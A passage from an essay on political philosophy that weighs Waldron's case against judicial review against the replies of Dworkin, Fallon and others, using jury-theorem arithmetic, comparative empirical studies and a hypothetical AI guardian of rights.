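The third supposed advantage is that judges must give reasons. Waldron replies that legislators give reasons as well, in debates that anyone can read, though lawyers learn to study only what judges write. He also thinks the judges' reasons are often poor. In *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that established a right to abortion in the United States, he finds that only a couple of paragraphs out of about fifty pages discuss the moral importance of reproductive rights. The few paragraphs on the status of the fetus mostly describe how widely opinions differ. The result may be appealing, he says, but the reasoning is "thread-bare".

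He compares this with a 1966 House of Commons debate on a bill to liberalise abortion law, which fills about a hundred pages of the official record. Labour and Conservative members spoke on both sides, discussing the status of the fetus, the predicament of pregnant women and how far the law should intervene in private moral choices. The bill's supporters won, and Parliament eventually enacted it. Norman St John-Stevas, a Catholic member who voted against it, praised the quality of the debate and the way the sponsor had introduced the bill. In the same decade Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder and legalised homosexual conduct between consenting adults, which makes it harder to claim that popular majorities never uphold minority rights.

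Waldron compares an unusually good debate with an opinion that even some supporters of abortion rights find weak. Party leaders had suspended their usual discipline, so members could say what they thought. He accepts that legislators sometimes panic or just repeat slogans, but he treats this as a departure from what legislatures are for, while treating preoccupation with text and precedent as normal for courts. He is therefore comparing how courts usually behave with how legislatures ought to behave. His core case assumes a legislature in good working order, but good procedures do not guarantee debates like the one in 1966.

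Elena Kagan, who later joined the Supreme Court, suggested to Waldron that courts protect legal rights, so it makes sense for them to reason like lawyers. He answered that legal argument is worth having only if it helps people address the human interests and liberties at stake. Whoever designed a binding AI guardian would face the same choice between legal and moral reasoning. If they told it to follow the constitution's text and earlier rulings, it would probably share the faults he finds in judges. If they told it to reason directly about morality, its decisions could no longer be defended as only applying the law.

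### Condorcet's arithmetic

Condorcet's jury theorem offers a different argument about outcomes, which depends on the number of voters and needs no claim about who debates better. Suppose a question has a right answer and three judges vote on it independently, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any of the three could be the one who errs. The majority is therefore right about 65 percent of the time.

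A majority of nine judges is right when at least five of them are. If each judge independently has a 0.6 chance of being right, the probabilities that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine are right are about 0.251, 0.251, 0.161, 0.060 and 0.010, which add up to 0.733.

A larger group can make up for less skilled members. If 501 independent legislators each have only a 55 percent chance of being right, about 276 of them will be right on average, and a majority needs 251. The standard deviation is about 11, so fewer than 251 will be right in roughly one decision out of eighty.

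| Who votes | Chance that each member is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 independent judges | 60% | 65% |
| 9 independent judges | 60% | 73% |
| 501 independent legislators | 55% | 99% |
| 501 legislators, 261 of whom follow one leader | 55% | 55% |
| 501 independent legislators | 45% | 1% |

The last row of the table gives the result when voters do slightly worse than chance. On disputed questions of rights, there is no agreed way to tell whether legislators, or judges, are right more than half the time.

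The theorem also fails when members do not vote independently. Suppose one party holds 261 of the 501 seats and its members always vote as their leader tells them. The other 240 votes cannot change the result, so the legislature is right as often as the leader, 55 percent of the time. The party could recover most of the gain if its members first voted by their own judgment in a private meeting and then all supported the result, since a majority of 261 independent members would be right about 95 percent of the time. Likewise, if five of nine judges always vote together because they share one view of the constitution, the court is no more accurate than one of them.

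Copies of an AI model are an extreme case of bloc voting, in which a thousand votes can count as roughly one. A model might answer six out of every ten questions about rights correctly in 95 percent of its runs, and the other four wrongly in 95 percent of its runs. A single run would then be right 59 percent of the time. If a thousand copies voted, the majority would almost always give the model's usual answer, so it would be right 60 percent of the time. A million copies would do no better, because voting removes random differences between runs but not errors that every copy shares.

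A panel of models from different companies would do somewhat better. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models probably share many errors. When *n* voters' answers have a correlation of *r*, the voters are roughly equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent voters. Nine models with a correlation of one half would be equivalent to fewer than two independent voters. Judges who attended the same law schools are not fully independent either, but they have at least lived separate lives.

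### Whether it helps to be free from elections

*In Defense of Judicial Review* (Doherty and Pevnick 2010) argues for courts without claiming that judges are wiser than legislators. It starts from public opinion in the United States, where about 90 percent of people in an influential early survey supported freedom of speech whatever a person's views. Support falls when the question names an unpopular group. In the General Social Survey, a large regular poll of Americans, 62 percent would let a racist give a speech in their community, and only 43 percent would let a Muslim hostile to the United States do so.

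Voters have acted on such attitudes. Doherty and Pevnick cite Barbara Gamble's study of three decades of ballot measures, in which voters approved more than three-quarters of the measures against civil rights but only a third of all substantive measures. A legislator seeking re-election can gain by attacking people whom voters dislike, especially people who cannot vote, but a judge appointed for life gains nothing by doing so.

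Doherty and Pevnick's main example is a 1975 Texas law that withheld state money for the schooling of children who were in the country illegally and let school districts turn them away. Texas defended the law as a way to save money and discourage illegal immigration. Barring the children's parents from jobs would have discouraged immigration more effectively, but Doherty and Pevnick note that powerful businesses that depended on the labour would have opposed that. They read the law as a symbolic gesture against a group with no votes. The Supreme Court overturned it in 1982 after considering whether the children had a right to free public schooling.

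This argument gives courts an advantage, but a smaller one than it first seems. Gamble studied decisions that voters made directly, whereas Waldron defends elected legislatures, whose members debate before they vote. Doherty and Pevnick also report that political elites are consistently more tolerant than the general public. Legislators belong to that elite, so this finding counts partly in their favour, even if elections push them back towards public opinion. A judge who has no reason to harm an unpopular group may still have no particular reason to help it, or may not understand it, as Raz feared. Doherty and Pevnick themselves make a modest claim, saying that their argument is consistent with weak review or with a rule that makes it easier for legislators to overturn judges.

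An AI guardian would not need votes either, so a defender could make the same argument for it. But the company or government that trained and maintained the system would have its own interests and be well placed to influence the system's answers.

### What the cross-country evidence shows

If courts with strong review protect rights better, written rights should make more difference in countries that have such courts. Chilton and Versteeg (2018) tested this in *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights* for nine rights: freedom of religion, expression and movement; the rights to form unions and political parties; gender equality; freedom from torture; and the rights to education and healthcare.

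For each right, they compared what a country's constitution promises with what its government does. They measured practice mostly with scores that researchers derived from US State Department and Amnesty International reports. For education and healthcare, they used government spending as a share of the economy. They counted a country as having a constitutional court only if its judges were independent and could review laws under the constitution.

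Countries that write a right into their constitution may differ from other countries in many ways. To allow for this, Chilton and Versteeg used data on 87 possible constitutional rights to estimate how likely each country was to adopt a given right in a given year. They then matched years in which a country had the right with similar years in which a country lacked it. Using these matches, they estimated whether the right was linked to better practice, and whether the link was stronger where an independent court could enforce it. They controlled for factors such as wealth, democracy and war.

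The rights to form unions and parties and to practise a religion were associated with better protection in practice, but constitutional courts did not reliably strengthen the effect of any right. In the main analysis, four of the nine estimates of the courts' added effect were positive and five were negative. The only statistically significant estimate, for freedom of movement, was negative and so large that a few unusual countries probably produced it. In other versions of the analysis, courts sometimes appeared to help with religion, torture or speech, but the results changed with the method.

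Chilton and Versteeg conclude that they cannot reject the hypothesis that courts have no effect, which is weaker than showing that courts have none. For religion, the estimate was 0.96 with a standard error of 0.63, so the data are compatible with no benefit or a large one. Some samples were small. The analysis of free expression used only 204 country-years because almost every constitution promises free speech, leaving few countries to compare. The sample also included dictatorships, where Waldron's argument does not apply, and Chilton and Versteeg say that courts in long-standing democracies may do better.

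Earlier research is mixed. Chilton and Versteeg cite many studies finding that countries with independent courts show more respect for rights in general, and they find the same correlation. But few studies asked whether courts make constitutional promises more effective. Frank Cross, who compared 53 countries in 1999, found that independent courts did not improve the enforcement of constitutional protections against unreasonable searches. Charles Crabtree and Michael Nelson found in 2017 that independent courts weakened the effect of some constitutional rights and made no significant difference to others.

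Chilton, in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), introduces his book with Versteeg, for which they collected the rights in the constitutions of 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. Linos (2021), reviewing the book in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, explains that they also compared practice before and after a country adopted a right. They argue that rights to religion, unions and parties work better because churches, unions and parties have members and money to defend them, whereas future torture victims have no such organisation. Linos calls it a powerful and provocative finding that this account does not necessarily depend on democracy or independent courts.

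The account also fits what happened after two famous South African rulings. The Constitutional Court ruled in favour of a right to housing in 2000, and in 2002 it ruled that the government must provide a drug against HIV. The government never fully carried out the housing decision, but it did carry out the drug decision. Scholars whom Chilton and Versteeg cite attribute the difference to a campaign group that kept up pressure on the government.

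Gerald Rosenberg made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Hollow Hope*, a study of whether American courts can bring about social change. As Chilton and Versteeg summarise it, the Supreme Court issued many important decisions protecting rights, but many were ignored by officials or had little effect. The hardest case for either side is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in schools. The legal scholar Pamela Karlan, writing in Boston Review, agrees that *Brown* achieved very little integration by itself. She adds that the Court's condemnation of segregation gave crucial support to the movement that won the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gave the government better tools to end segregation.

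On Karlan's account, the court and the legislature each contributed something. Landau's *Substitute and Complement Theories of Judicial Review* distinguishes the theory that courts are unnecessary where rights have political support from the theory that courts and political support work together. If they work together, asking which institution protects rights better may be the wrong question. But *Brown* may not have needed strong review to help the movement. A court that could only declare segregation unlawful might also have encouraged the movement, though the southern states would have had one less reason to comply.

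### Selection effects and the meaning of "better"

All these comparisons suffer from selection effects, because the cases researchers can observe differ systematically from those they cannot. Chilton and Versteeg argue that scholars of comparative law concentrate on a few countries with active courts, such as India, South Africa and Colombia, and so overestimate what courts achieve. The link between independent courts and respect for rights may also run the other way, because a government that already respects rights is more likely to tolerate independent judges. Matching similar countries reduces this problem, but only for the differences researchers can measure.

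Selection bias can also make courts look weaker than they are. Between 1990 and 1995 Hungary's constitutional court struck down about a third of the laws it reviewed. After 2010 a new government changed how judges were appointed, enlarged the court and removed many financial matters from its jurisdiction. Data on independent courts exclude a court once it loses its independence, so they may overrepresent courts that avoided confrontation. In the 1950s the political scientist Robert Dahl observed that the US Supreme Court's views rarely differed from those of the lawmaking majority for long. Such a court will seldom protect a minority from that majority, but we cannot infer from this what a bolder court would achieve if a government left it alone.

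Researchers also see only the disputes that reach a court. Torturers work in secret and usually outside the law, so there is rarely a statute for judges to strike down. Lawsuits about social rights come mostly from people who can afford lawyers. Landau found that in Colombia such suits tended to direct money towards people with higher incomes. A court may also influence laws it never reviews. Legislators who expect a lawsuit may drop an unjust bill, or pass a careless one and leave the judges to fix it.

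Doherty and Pevnick point out that researchers cannot rank courts and legislatures by how well they protect rights, even with perfect data, unless they already have a correct theory of rights. If everyone agreed on such a theory, they add, the debate over judicial review would be moot. Someone who thinks that workers have a right to decent conditions would count about 170 of the labour rulings as violating rights, while a committed believer in freedom of contract would count the same rulings as protecting them.

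Chilton and Versteeg partly avoid this problem because they study whether governments do what their constitutions promise, and almost everyone agrees that torturing prisoners breaks a promise not to torture. But Waldron is mostly concerned with questions such as abortion and affirmative action, on which people disagree about what the promise means. Chilton and Versteeg's nine measures cannot show whether a court or a parliament answers those questions better. So the evidence gives some support to Waldron's claim that courts have no clear advantage, but mainly for rights whose meaning few people dispute, which are not his main concern.

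Doherty and Pevnick's own solution is to compare incentives, as Kavanagh suggests, because people who disagree about immigration can still agree that judges do not face elections. This comparison can reveal a source of bias, but not how often either institution gets the answer right. Anyone trying to prove that an AI guardian protects rights better than a parliament would face the same difficulty. Testers could check the system on questions with agreed answers, such as whether the police may torture a suspect. To test it on abortion, they would first have to decide for themselves the questions they wanted the guardian to decide.

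## Dworkin's reply: rights as conditions of democracy

Ronald Dworkin thought that critics of judicial review had misunderstood democracy. Waldron says that citizens lose something when a court overrides their legislature, even if the court is right about their rights. In *Freedom's Law* (1996), Dworkin argued that a correct ruling on the conditions of democracy takes nothing away from democracy. If so, defenders of courts need not show that better protection of rights makes up for a less equal say.

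### Why outnumbering people is not enough

Many critics of courts assume that important political decisions should be the ones most citizens favour, or would favour with enough information and time to think. Dworkin calls this the majoritarian premise and rejects it. Waldron illustrates Dworkin's point with terrorists who decide a captive's fate by majority vote and let him vote too. The vote has no authority over the captive because the others do not regard him as an equal.

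In his published lecture *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), Dworkin had already asked what it means for a people to govern itself. He doubted that the main complaint against judges was that nobody elects them, because a defence secretary is also unelected and can do far more damage. He thought the deeper complaint was that a constitution tells officials to defy the majority. Whether this is undemocratic, he argued, depends on how a people acts together. Dworkin calls a group's action statistical when it is only the sum of what its members do separately, as when currency traders push up the price of the yen. An orchestra, by contrast, acts communally, because each musician intends to contribute to a joint performance.

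Dworkin thinks democracy is communal in this sense. He later called it a partnership in which the people govern themselves "as members of a cooperative joint venture with equal standing" (quoted in The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts*). A majority can speak for everyone only if the people it outvotes are partners too. They must be able to take part in politics, and the community must treat their interests with appropriate concern. It must also not dictate their fundamental ethical convictions, since nobody could belong with self-respect to a community that did. Waldron is unsure about this last condition but accepts that some conditions of this kind exist.

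The American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely had made a narrower argument, that some limits on majorities make democracy possible. If officials can censor the press, for example, an election does not show what informed voters want. But Ely did not think this reasoning covered abortion or homosexuality, where the losers may simply hold unpopular views, and Dworkin noted that it does not seem to cover freedom of worship either. Dworkin's own conditions cover much more. A ban on a religion violates them because it fails to treat believers as partners, even though they can still vote. By this standard, most of the disputes that concern Waldron could count as disputes about the conditions of democracy.

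### When the court is right

Suppose a legislature bans flag-burning and a court strikes down the ban. Dworkin's argument has these steps.

1. A majority's decision has moral authority over the people it outvotes only if the conditions of democracy hold.
2. A law that breaches one of these conditions makes the society less democratic.
3. A court that correctly strikes down such a law therefore makes the society more democratic, at no cost to democracy.
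4. A court that strikes down a law by mistake damages democracy, but no more than a legislature does when its own mistake about the conditions stands.
5. So a society should give these questions to whichever institution is most likely to answer them correctly and to secure stable compliance with the answers.

Dworkin sums up step 4 by writing that "the possibility of error is symmetrical". He calls the standard in step 5 "result-driven" and accepts that in some countries the legislature may meet it best.

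Dworkin's argument therefore permits judicial review without requiring it. He writes that democracy "does not insist on judges having the last word", but it does not forbid it either. Elsewhere in the book he calls deference to temporary majorities on individual rights "brutal and alien", but Waldron treats the milder position as Dworkin's considered view. To recommend courts for a particular country, Dworkin must also show that they would decide questions about rights better there, and the evidence on that is weak.

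He also limits the argument to questions about democracy. He concedes that if unelected experts could overrule any law they thought unjust, and always replaced the legislature's income tax with a fairer one, there would still be "a loss in self-government which the merits of their decision could not extinguish". He and Waldron therefore agree that such rulings on taxes reduce self-government, but disagree about rulings on flag-burning.

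### The forum of principle

In an older argument for courts, from the 1980s, Dworkin described the Supreme Court as a forum of principle, where people settle claims about rights by argument instead of political power. In *Freedom's Law* he added that courts can improve debate outside the courtroom. He suggested that when people expect judges to settle an issue on constitutional principles, they argue about political morality from the start, and that a major ruling keeps the argument going for years. He thought *Roe v. Wade* taught Americans to separate the question of whether abortion is wrong from the question of whether the government may forbid it.

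Waldron answers that people in Britain and New Zealand debate abortion at least as well without a court to settle it. British writers also understood Dworkin's distinction without a judge's help. After a 1957 official report on homosexual offences, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the judge Lord Devlin argued about whether the law should enforce morality, though Parliament would make the decision. Waldron says other countries could discuss the danger of executing innocent people, while Americans debating capital punishment had to argue about the phrase "cruel and unusual". Waldron and Dworkin are both relying on impressions here, and Dworkin offered his claim tentatively.

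Waldron has a stronger objection, which does not depend on whose debates are better. He understands political deliberation as discussion among people who are about to make a decision together. Citizens who guess what the Supreme Court will do next may argue well and learn a good deal, but they are not deliberating in this sense because the Court will make the decision.

### The right answer from the wrong person

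Waldron's main objection is that Dworkin treats a decision about democracy as if it were a decision made democratically. Suppose Britain cannot agree on whether to adopt proportional representation, the Queen loses patience and imposes it, and the new system really is more democratic. By Dworkin's reasoning, the country has lost nothing. Waldron thinks it would be clearer to say that the Queen settled a question about democracy undemocratically, even though she got the answer right.

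Dworkin might reply that the Queen broke the law, whereas a court with a constitutional power of review does not. Waldron answers that her breach matters because she made a decision that belonged to the people or their representatives. He makes the same point with a procedure that excludes women, who could object to it on grounds of equality even if the question being decided were how majority voting should work.

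Waldron also thinks that when an elected legislature gets a question about democracy wrong, citizens can at least say that the mistake was their own, whereas if a court gets it wrong they have to live with someone else's mistake.

Suppose a correct answer about the conditions of democracy is worth ten points, and an answer from the citizens' own representatives is worth two more, whether or not it is correct. Dworkin ignores the two points, so he would choose a court that was even slightly more reliable than the legislature. Waldron counts them, so he would choose the court only if it were right more often by over twenty percentage points. Nobody can measure these values, but the example shows that Waldron can admit that a correct ruling improves democracy and still say that something is lost when a court makes it.

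### Two readings of Dworkin's premise

Dworkin could answer that the legislature earns the two points only if the majority already has authority, and that a majority has none when it breaches the conditions of democracy. Waldron replies that this premise can mean two things.

On the strict reading, majority rule is legitimate only among people who hold the correct view of one another's rights and act on it. Waldron says no imaginable political system could meet this condition. On the looser reading, majority rule is legitimate among people who take one another's rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what they are. Waldron accepts this condition, but the citizens of his core case already meet it. If they ban flag-burning after an honest debate, they may be mistaken, but their legislature keeps its authority.

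The looser reading seems too weak. Women were not equal partners while men denied them the vote, even if those men acted in good faith. A better version would require good faith and also rule out serious failures of equal treatment. Waldron could probably accept that, since he excludes societies with pervasive prejudice from the core case. But then Dworkin's premise gives courts no advantage inside the core case, and Waldron admits that his argument may not hold outside it.

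Waldron adds that a majority's contempt for a minority would undermine courts as well, because judges come from the same society and its politicians usually choose them. Dworkin's argument therefore applies only where a law is bad enough to destroy the majority's authority but the society can still have a legitimate court. This can happen, for example, when a national court reviews the laws of a region whose majority is hostile to a minority, as in the school segregation cases in the American South.

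He also points out that when a legislature votes to ban flag-burning, people are still free to burn flags, so the vote takes place under conditions that even opponents of the ban consider fair. If the ban damages democracy, it casts doubt on later votes and later court rulings. This timing is awkward for Dworkin because his own example is a law that takes away a freedom people already have.

### What survives of the reply

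Kaufman and Runnels (2016) argue in *The Core of an Unqualified Case for Judicial Review* that Waldron misdescribes his opponents. They say he treats them as consequentialists, who judge institutions by their results, while Dworkin and others value rights as part of what makes a government democratic. Kaufman and Runnels add that Waldron avoids this argument in 2006 by assuming that most people in the society already respect rights, which they find highly implausible.

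The first charge is partly right. Dworkin does not value free speech merely for its good effects. But when he has to choose who decides what free speech requires, he recommends a "result-driven" standard, so it is fair for Waldron to discuss results. Waldron also does answer the argument, briefly in the 2006 essay and at length in his 1999 book. The second charge is more serious, because the looser reading of Dworkin's premise helps Waldron only where citizens try to respect one another's rights. Kaufman and Runnels also go further than Dworkin's careful statement when they present judicial review as necessary for democratic self-government.

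Latham (2018), in *Dworkin's Incomplete Interpretation of Democracy*, accepts Dworkin's attack on the majoritarian premise but argues that Dworkin still starts from majority rule when he assesses particular institutions, and so misses the other virtues of a legislature. An assembly that includes people of many views may be a better example of partnership, Dworkin's own ideal, than a court is.

Dworkin still shows that a country with judicial review could be more democratic overall than the same country without it, because the content of a law can make a society more or less democratic. But this is a claim about the balance of gains and losses. The example of the Queen refutes his stronger claim that a correct ruling involves no loss at all.

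### A guardian that gives the right answers

Dworkin was writing about courts, but none of the five steps in his argument requires the decision-maker to be a judge, or even a person. He writes that judges' insight into great moral questions is "not spectacularly special". His reasoning implies that democracy would lose nothing if a binding AI guardian correctly disabled the ban on flag-burning. If the guardian were more reliable than both courts and legislatures, step 5 would favour giving it the decision, provided people would comply.

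*Scourge of the literal tendency*, a Times Higher Education review of *Freedom's Law*, describes the worry that Dworkin gives a small, unrepresentative elite a moral standing above everyone else. An AI system would avoid this complaint because it would not raise any judge above other citizens, though the people who built it might gain the same kind of standing.

Some parts of Dworkin's view transfer less easily. His concession about tax experts would apply to a machine, so a guardian could rule without any loss to democracy only on questions about democracy. But his conditions are so broad that someone would have to decide which questions count, and a guardian that decided this itself would set the limits of its own power. The forum of principle also depends on people believing that their arguments may change a ruling, now or later. A guardian that ignored public argument would give them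 little reason to take part. Step 5 would still have the problem of testing a guardian on disputed questions.

Dworkin's argument transfers easily to AI because it does not rest on reverence for judges. Waldron objects to this ease of transfer, though it might seem a strength. Suppose an AI system correctly settled every question about voting, speech and equal treatment. Citizens would have excellent democratic rights but would never again decide what those rights were. Dworkin's argument about correct rulings gives no reason to call this a loss, yet the situation resembles the rule of the tax experts, in which he did see a loss.

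Dworkin could appeal instead to the idea of partnership. An orchestra that plays a score its members chose is doing something different from one that plays whatever a machine selects, even if the machine selects better music. On this view, a court's ruling might count as an act of the people in a way that a machine's finding could not. But he would then have to admit that it matters who decides, as well as whether the decision is correct, and Waldron could again ask why the people should act through nine judges when they have an elected legislature.

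## Fallon's reply: a second veto on laws that may violate rights

Dworkin's argument supports courts only where they answer questions about rights more reliably than legislatures do. Richard Fallon, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, tried to defend judicial review without assuming that they do. In his 2008 reply to Waldron, he accepts for the sake of argument that judges in the core case are no more likely than legislators to be right about rights. He finds many arguments to the contrary troublingly elitist, since they rely on preferring the views of a few well-educated lawyers.

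Waldron asks which institution should decide, but Fallon points out that a society could use both. If a law survives only when the legislature and a court both think that it respects rights, fewer violations will get through, even if the court is no wiser than the legislature. The court will also strike down some laws that violate nobody's rights. Fallon thinks this is often worth accepting, because failing to protect a right is usually worse than protecting it too much.

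### Juries, presidents and the number of vetoes

Fallon compares the arrangement to a criminal trial. In American federal courts, all twelve jurors must agree before they convict, and each must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt. A majority vote on a lower standard of proof would produce more correct verdicts overall. Americans accept the extra mistakes because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Fallon admits that the comparison is imperfect, because prosecutors can retry a defendant when a jury fails to agree, whereas a legislature cannot simply pass a law again after the Supreme Court strikes it down.

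Fallon thinks lawmaking offers a closer analogy. A bill in the United States needs a majority in both houses of Congress, and the president may veto it. These hurdles make sense only if passing a bad law is generally worse than failing to pass a good one. Waldron favours two chambers as a check on a legislature's faults, so he cannot object to every device that makes laws harder to pass. He can still object that voters choose senators and presidents but not judges, so the analogy supports a second veto but doesn't show who should hold it.

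Fallon answers the objection that his argument could justify ten vetoes as well as two. He says that wrongly blocking laws and wrongly allowing them both do harm, so a sensible system has to balance the two risks. He adds that a veto makes most sense for an institution with a distinctive perspective, which may notice what others overlook. Judges see how a law works on particular facts, some of which even a competent legislature could not have foreseen. Their training also makes them attentive to rights as lawyers have historically understood them.

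Waldron's complaint that supreme courts lose sight of the individual weakens Fallon's argument less than it did Moore's. Fallon's argument requires only that lawsuits sometimes reveal an effect nobody predicted, not that judges gain moral insight from meeting a litigant. But a court with weak review could pass the same information to the legislature, and Fallon concedes that this particular advantage would largely disappear if legislators could override the ruling.

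### A worked example

An invented example shows what the argument requires. Suppose a legislature considers 1,000 bills, of which 100 would violate a right. It enacts 40 of those 100 and 700 of the other 900. A court then reviews all 740 laws. It strikes down 24 of the 40 laws that violate a right (60 percent) and mistakenly strikes down 70 of the 700 that don't (10 percent).

The court is no better than the legislature at spotting violations, since each stops 60 percent of those it sees. About three-quarters of the laws the court strikes down are sound. Before it acts, there are 40 mistakes about rights, all of them violations in force. Afterwards there are 86, because 16 violations remain and the court has struck down 70 sound laws. Review therefore more than doubles the number of mistakes while cutting the number of violations by more than half.

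The court prevents 24 violations but also strikes down 70 sound laws, so the veto is an improvement only if a violation is more than 70 ÷ 24, or about 2.9, times as bad as the loss of a sound law. The break-even figure is always the number of sound laws struck down divided by the number of violations prevented.

| Reviewer (invented figures) | Violations struck down, of 40 | Sound laws struck down, of 700 | Break-even figure |
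|---|---|---|---|
| Court that uses its own judgment | 24 | 70 | 2.9 |
| Court that strikes down only clear violations | 16 | 14 | 0.9 |
| Court that strikes down one law in ten at random | 4 | 70 | 17.5 |
| Reviewer with the legislature's blind spots | 8 | 70 | 8.75 |

Frank Cross, who made a similar case for extra vetoes in 2000, thought that even a wildly incompetent court would be a useful backstop. Fallon disagrees. The random court illustrates the problem, because it prevents four violations but also strikes down 70 sound laws.

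For someone who thinks a violation is five times as bad as the loss of a sound law, the cautious court is the best option. The less deferential court would prevent eight more violations but strike down 56 more sound laws, or seven for each violation prevented. Fallon does not settle how strict review should be, but he says that deference to the legislature is more attractive on his argument than on the view that judges know best.

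The figures also give a reason not to keep adding vetoes. A third body with the first court's error rates would stop about 10 of the 16 remaining violations but strike down 63 more sound laws, so its break-even figure would be about 6.6. A better legislature weakens the case for even one court. If the legislature had enacted only 10 violations, the court would have stopped six of them while still striking down 70 sound laws, and its break-even figure would have been nearly 12. This matters because Fallon defends courts in a society whose legislature already works well.

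Nobody knows the real numbers, and people who disagree about rights will also disagree about which laws violate them. Fallon offers no formula for the calculation, but he argues that ignoring outcomes because they are uncertain could itself be a serious mistake. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats uncertainty as proof that the two systems do equally well. But the citizen's loss of an equal say is certain, while the gain in rights is a guess, so she may reasonably give more weight to the loss.

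### When the law struck down protects a right

So far the example assumes that losing a sound law leaves everyone's rights intact. Fallon makes a similar assumption when he says that legislative action is more likely than inaction to violate fundamental rights. Tushnet (2010), in *How Different are Waldron's and Fallon's Core Cases*, calls this the "libertarian presupposition" and questions its implication that private violations of rights are less serious or less common than violations by legislation. An employer who refuses to hire black workers violates their rights even if no statute requires the refusal. If a court mistakenly strikes down a law against such discrimination, the violations continue.

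Suppose that 240 of the 700 sound laws protect people in this way, and that losing any one of them is as bad as one of the violations the court prevents. If the court strikes down a tenth of them, those 24 losses do as much harm as the 24 violations it prevents. The court also strikes down 46 other sound laws, so the veto does net harm no matter how much worse a violation is than the loss of one of those other laws.

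Fallon sees this danger and cites *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 decision that denied Congress the power to keep slavery out of the territories. He also discusses political scientist Ran Hirschl's study of Israel, Canada, South Africa and New Zealand after they adopted bills of rights. Hirschl found that courts there had expanded privacy, free expression and formal equality but had done little to reduce economic inequality, and had sometimes blocked laws meant to reduce it.

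Fallon still thinks that people designing constitutions in most Western democracies could reasonably assume that new laws threaten rights more than inaction does. To avoid blocking laws that protect rights, he would have courts uphold any law that promotes one group's rights without threatening another's fundamental rights. Courts could also largely leave economic regulation alone, since it does not usually threaten fundamental rights. These exemptions would help, but judges would have to apply them. Judges in the Lochner era believed that freedom of contract was fundamental, so the exemptions might not have stopped them from striking down economic regulation.

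### When both sides claim a right

Fallon's argument also does not apply when two fundamental rights conflict. A legislature may ban hate speech to secure equal protection for minorities, while opponents say the ban violates freedom of expression. If the court protects the speakers too much, it protects the minorities too little, so neither error is safer. Since Fallon has granted that legislators are as likely as judges to be right, he sees no good reason for judicial review in such cases.

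Fallon tentatively suggests that courts ask at the start of a case whether people could reasonably see a conflict between fundamental rights. If so, the court would either decline to rule or let the legislature override its ruling. He admits that this would cause resentment, because a court that gave a final ruling would be telling one side that its claim to a right was unreasonable as well as mistaken.

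This excludes many of the disputed cases from Fallon's argument. By the same reasoning, abortion would usually fall outside strong review, because opponents claim a right for the fetus and supporters claim one for the woman. The Massachusetts marriage ruling fits Fallon's argument much better. If the judges misread the state constitution, some couples gained a status they had no right to, but it is hard to see which fundamental right anyone else lost.

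### More than one source of legitimacy

Fallon must still explain to citizens why judges should overrule their representatives. He agrees with Waldron that a legitimate government gives people reason to accept decisions they think wrong. An equal vote is one such reason. Another, he argues, is that the decision came from a system designed to reach sensible results and to make violations of rights unlikely. He points out that most Americans do not think it unfair that the unelected Federal Reserve sets interest rates, though people reasonably disagree about those too.

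Fallon also treats legitimacy as a property of the whole system. A dictator who respected every right except the right to vote would probably not be legitimate, so a government needs some democratic credentials. But a country whose elected legislature makes most of the important decisions already has them. Giving a court a role might make the country slightly less democratic but more legitimate overall, provided the court reduces rights violations.

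Fallon also thinks it matters how the court got its power. Citizens may have voted to create judicial review, and later generations may see themselves as part of the same project of self-government. Few Americans doubt that a law Congress passed in 1889 can bind them, although none of them voted for that Congress. Waldron had written in *Law and Disagreement* that people who put a right beyond the reach of ordinary lawmaking are confident in their own view and mistrust future legislators. Fallon replies that precautions need not be insulting. Groups deciding whether to form a country may reasonably ask for guarantees before they join, and a healthy society may want protection in case its legislature deteriorates.

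Concern about American institutions has grown since then, but it centres on a president rather than a legislature, and Waldron never objected to courts checking presidents. *To Keep Government Generally Within the Bounds of Law* (Crocker, 2026) introduces a Harvard symposium on attacks on judicial review by the president and his allies. The symposium was dedicated to Fallon after his death.

Fallon's account of legitimacy shows that a country does not become illegitimate just because it has a constitutional court. It does less to answer Waldron's claim that an override wrongs the citizen, because a system can be legitimate overall and still treat her unfairly in one respect. Whether better results excuse that unfairness depends on how important her equal say is. Fallon acknowledges that if collective self-government were a right as important as free speech, there would be no sound reason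 to err towards overprotecting other rights. He finds it reasonable to rank self-government lower but does not defend the ranking.

Waldron thinks a court takes something from citizens even when it rules correctly, so in the example this loss occurs with each of the 94 laws the court strikes down. If each such loss is as bad as losing one sound law, the total harm from the court's rulings is 70 + 94, or 164, and the break-even figure rises from 2.9 to about 6.8.

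Fallon thinks that in a healthy society, court rulings on fundamental rights should have only mild protection from ordinary legislation, so that democratic institutions can revisit the balance from time to time. Tushnet concludes that Fallon's case for judicial review and Waldron's case against it are quite similar once readers consider their conditions and qualifications, and he attributes the dramatic labels "for" and "against" to the two men's different dispositions. They still differ in principle, because Waldron would let a simple majority have the last word and Fallon would sometimes require more support.

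### A second veto without judges

Allan Hutchinson, a Canadian legal theorist, thinks that Waldron and Fallon both concede too much. In *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*, Hutchinson (2008) argues that they compare institutions by how often those institutions decide rights questions correctly, which assumes a standard of correctness outside democratic debate. He denies that such a standard exists. On his view, a right exists and is justified to the extent that a vibrant democracy continues to believe in it. Without an independent standard, nobody can say that courts produce better results overall, so institutions can be judged only by the quality of their procedures.

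Fallon had already partly answered this. He notes that people who doubt that morality has objective foundations still have moral convictions and act on them. A community could believe that it is worse to jail an innocent critic than to tolerate a harmful speech, and could create a second veto for that reason, without settling any philosophical question. On Hutchinson's view, rights depend on what a democracy continues to accept, so a minority has trouble arguing that a fair and open vote got its rights wrong. Waldron can argue this because he allows that there may be a truth about rights that the majority has missed.

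Hutchinson nevertheless keeps the idea of several vetoes. He does not want an all-powerful legislature, and he would welcome a body that reviews laws a second time if it were more representative and publicly accountable than a court. He suggests bodies that involve citizens directly and include non-lawyers, and that fundamental laws might lapse every decade so that assemblies could reconsider them.

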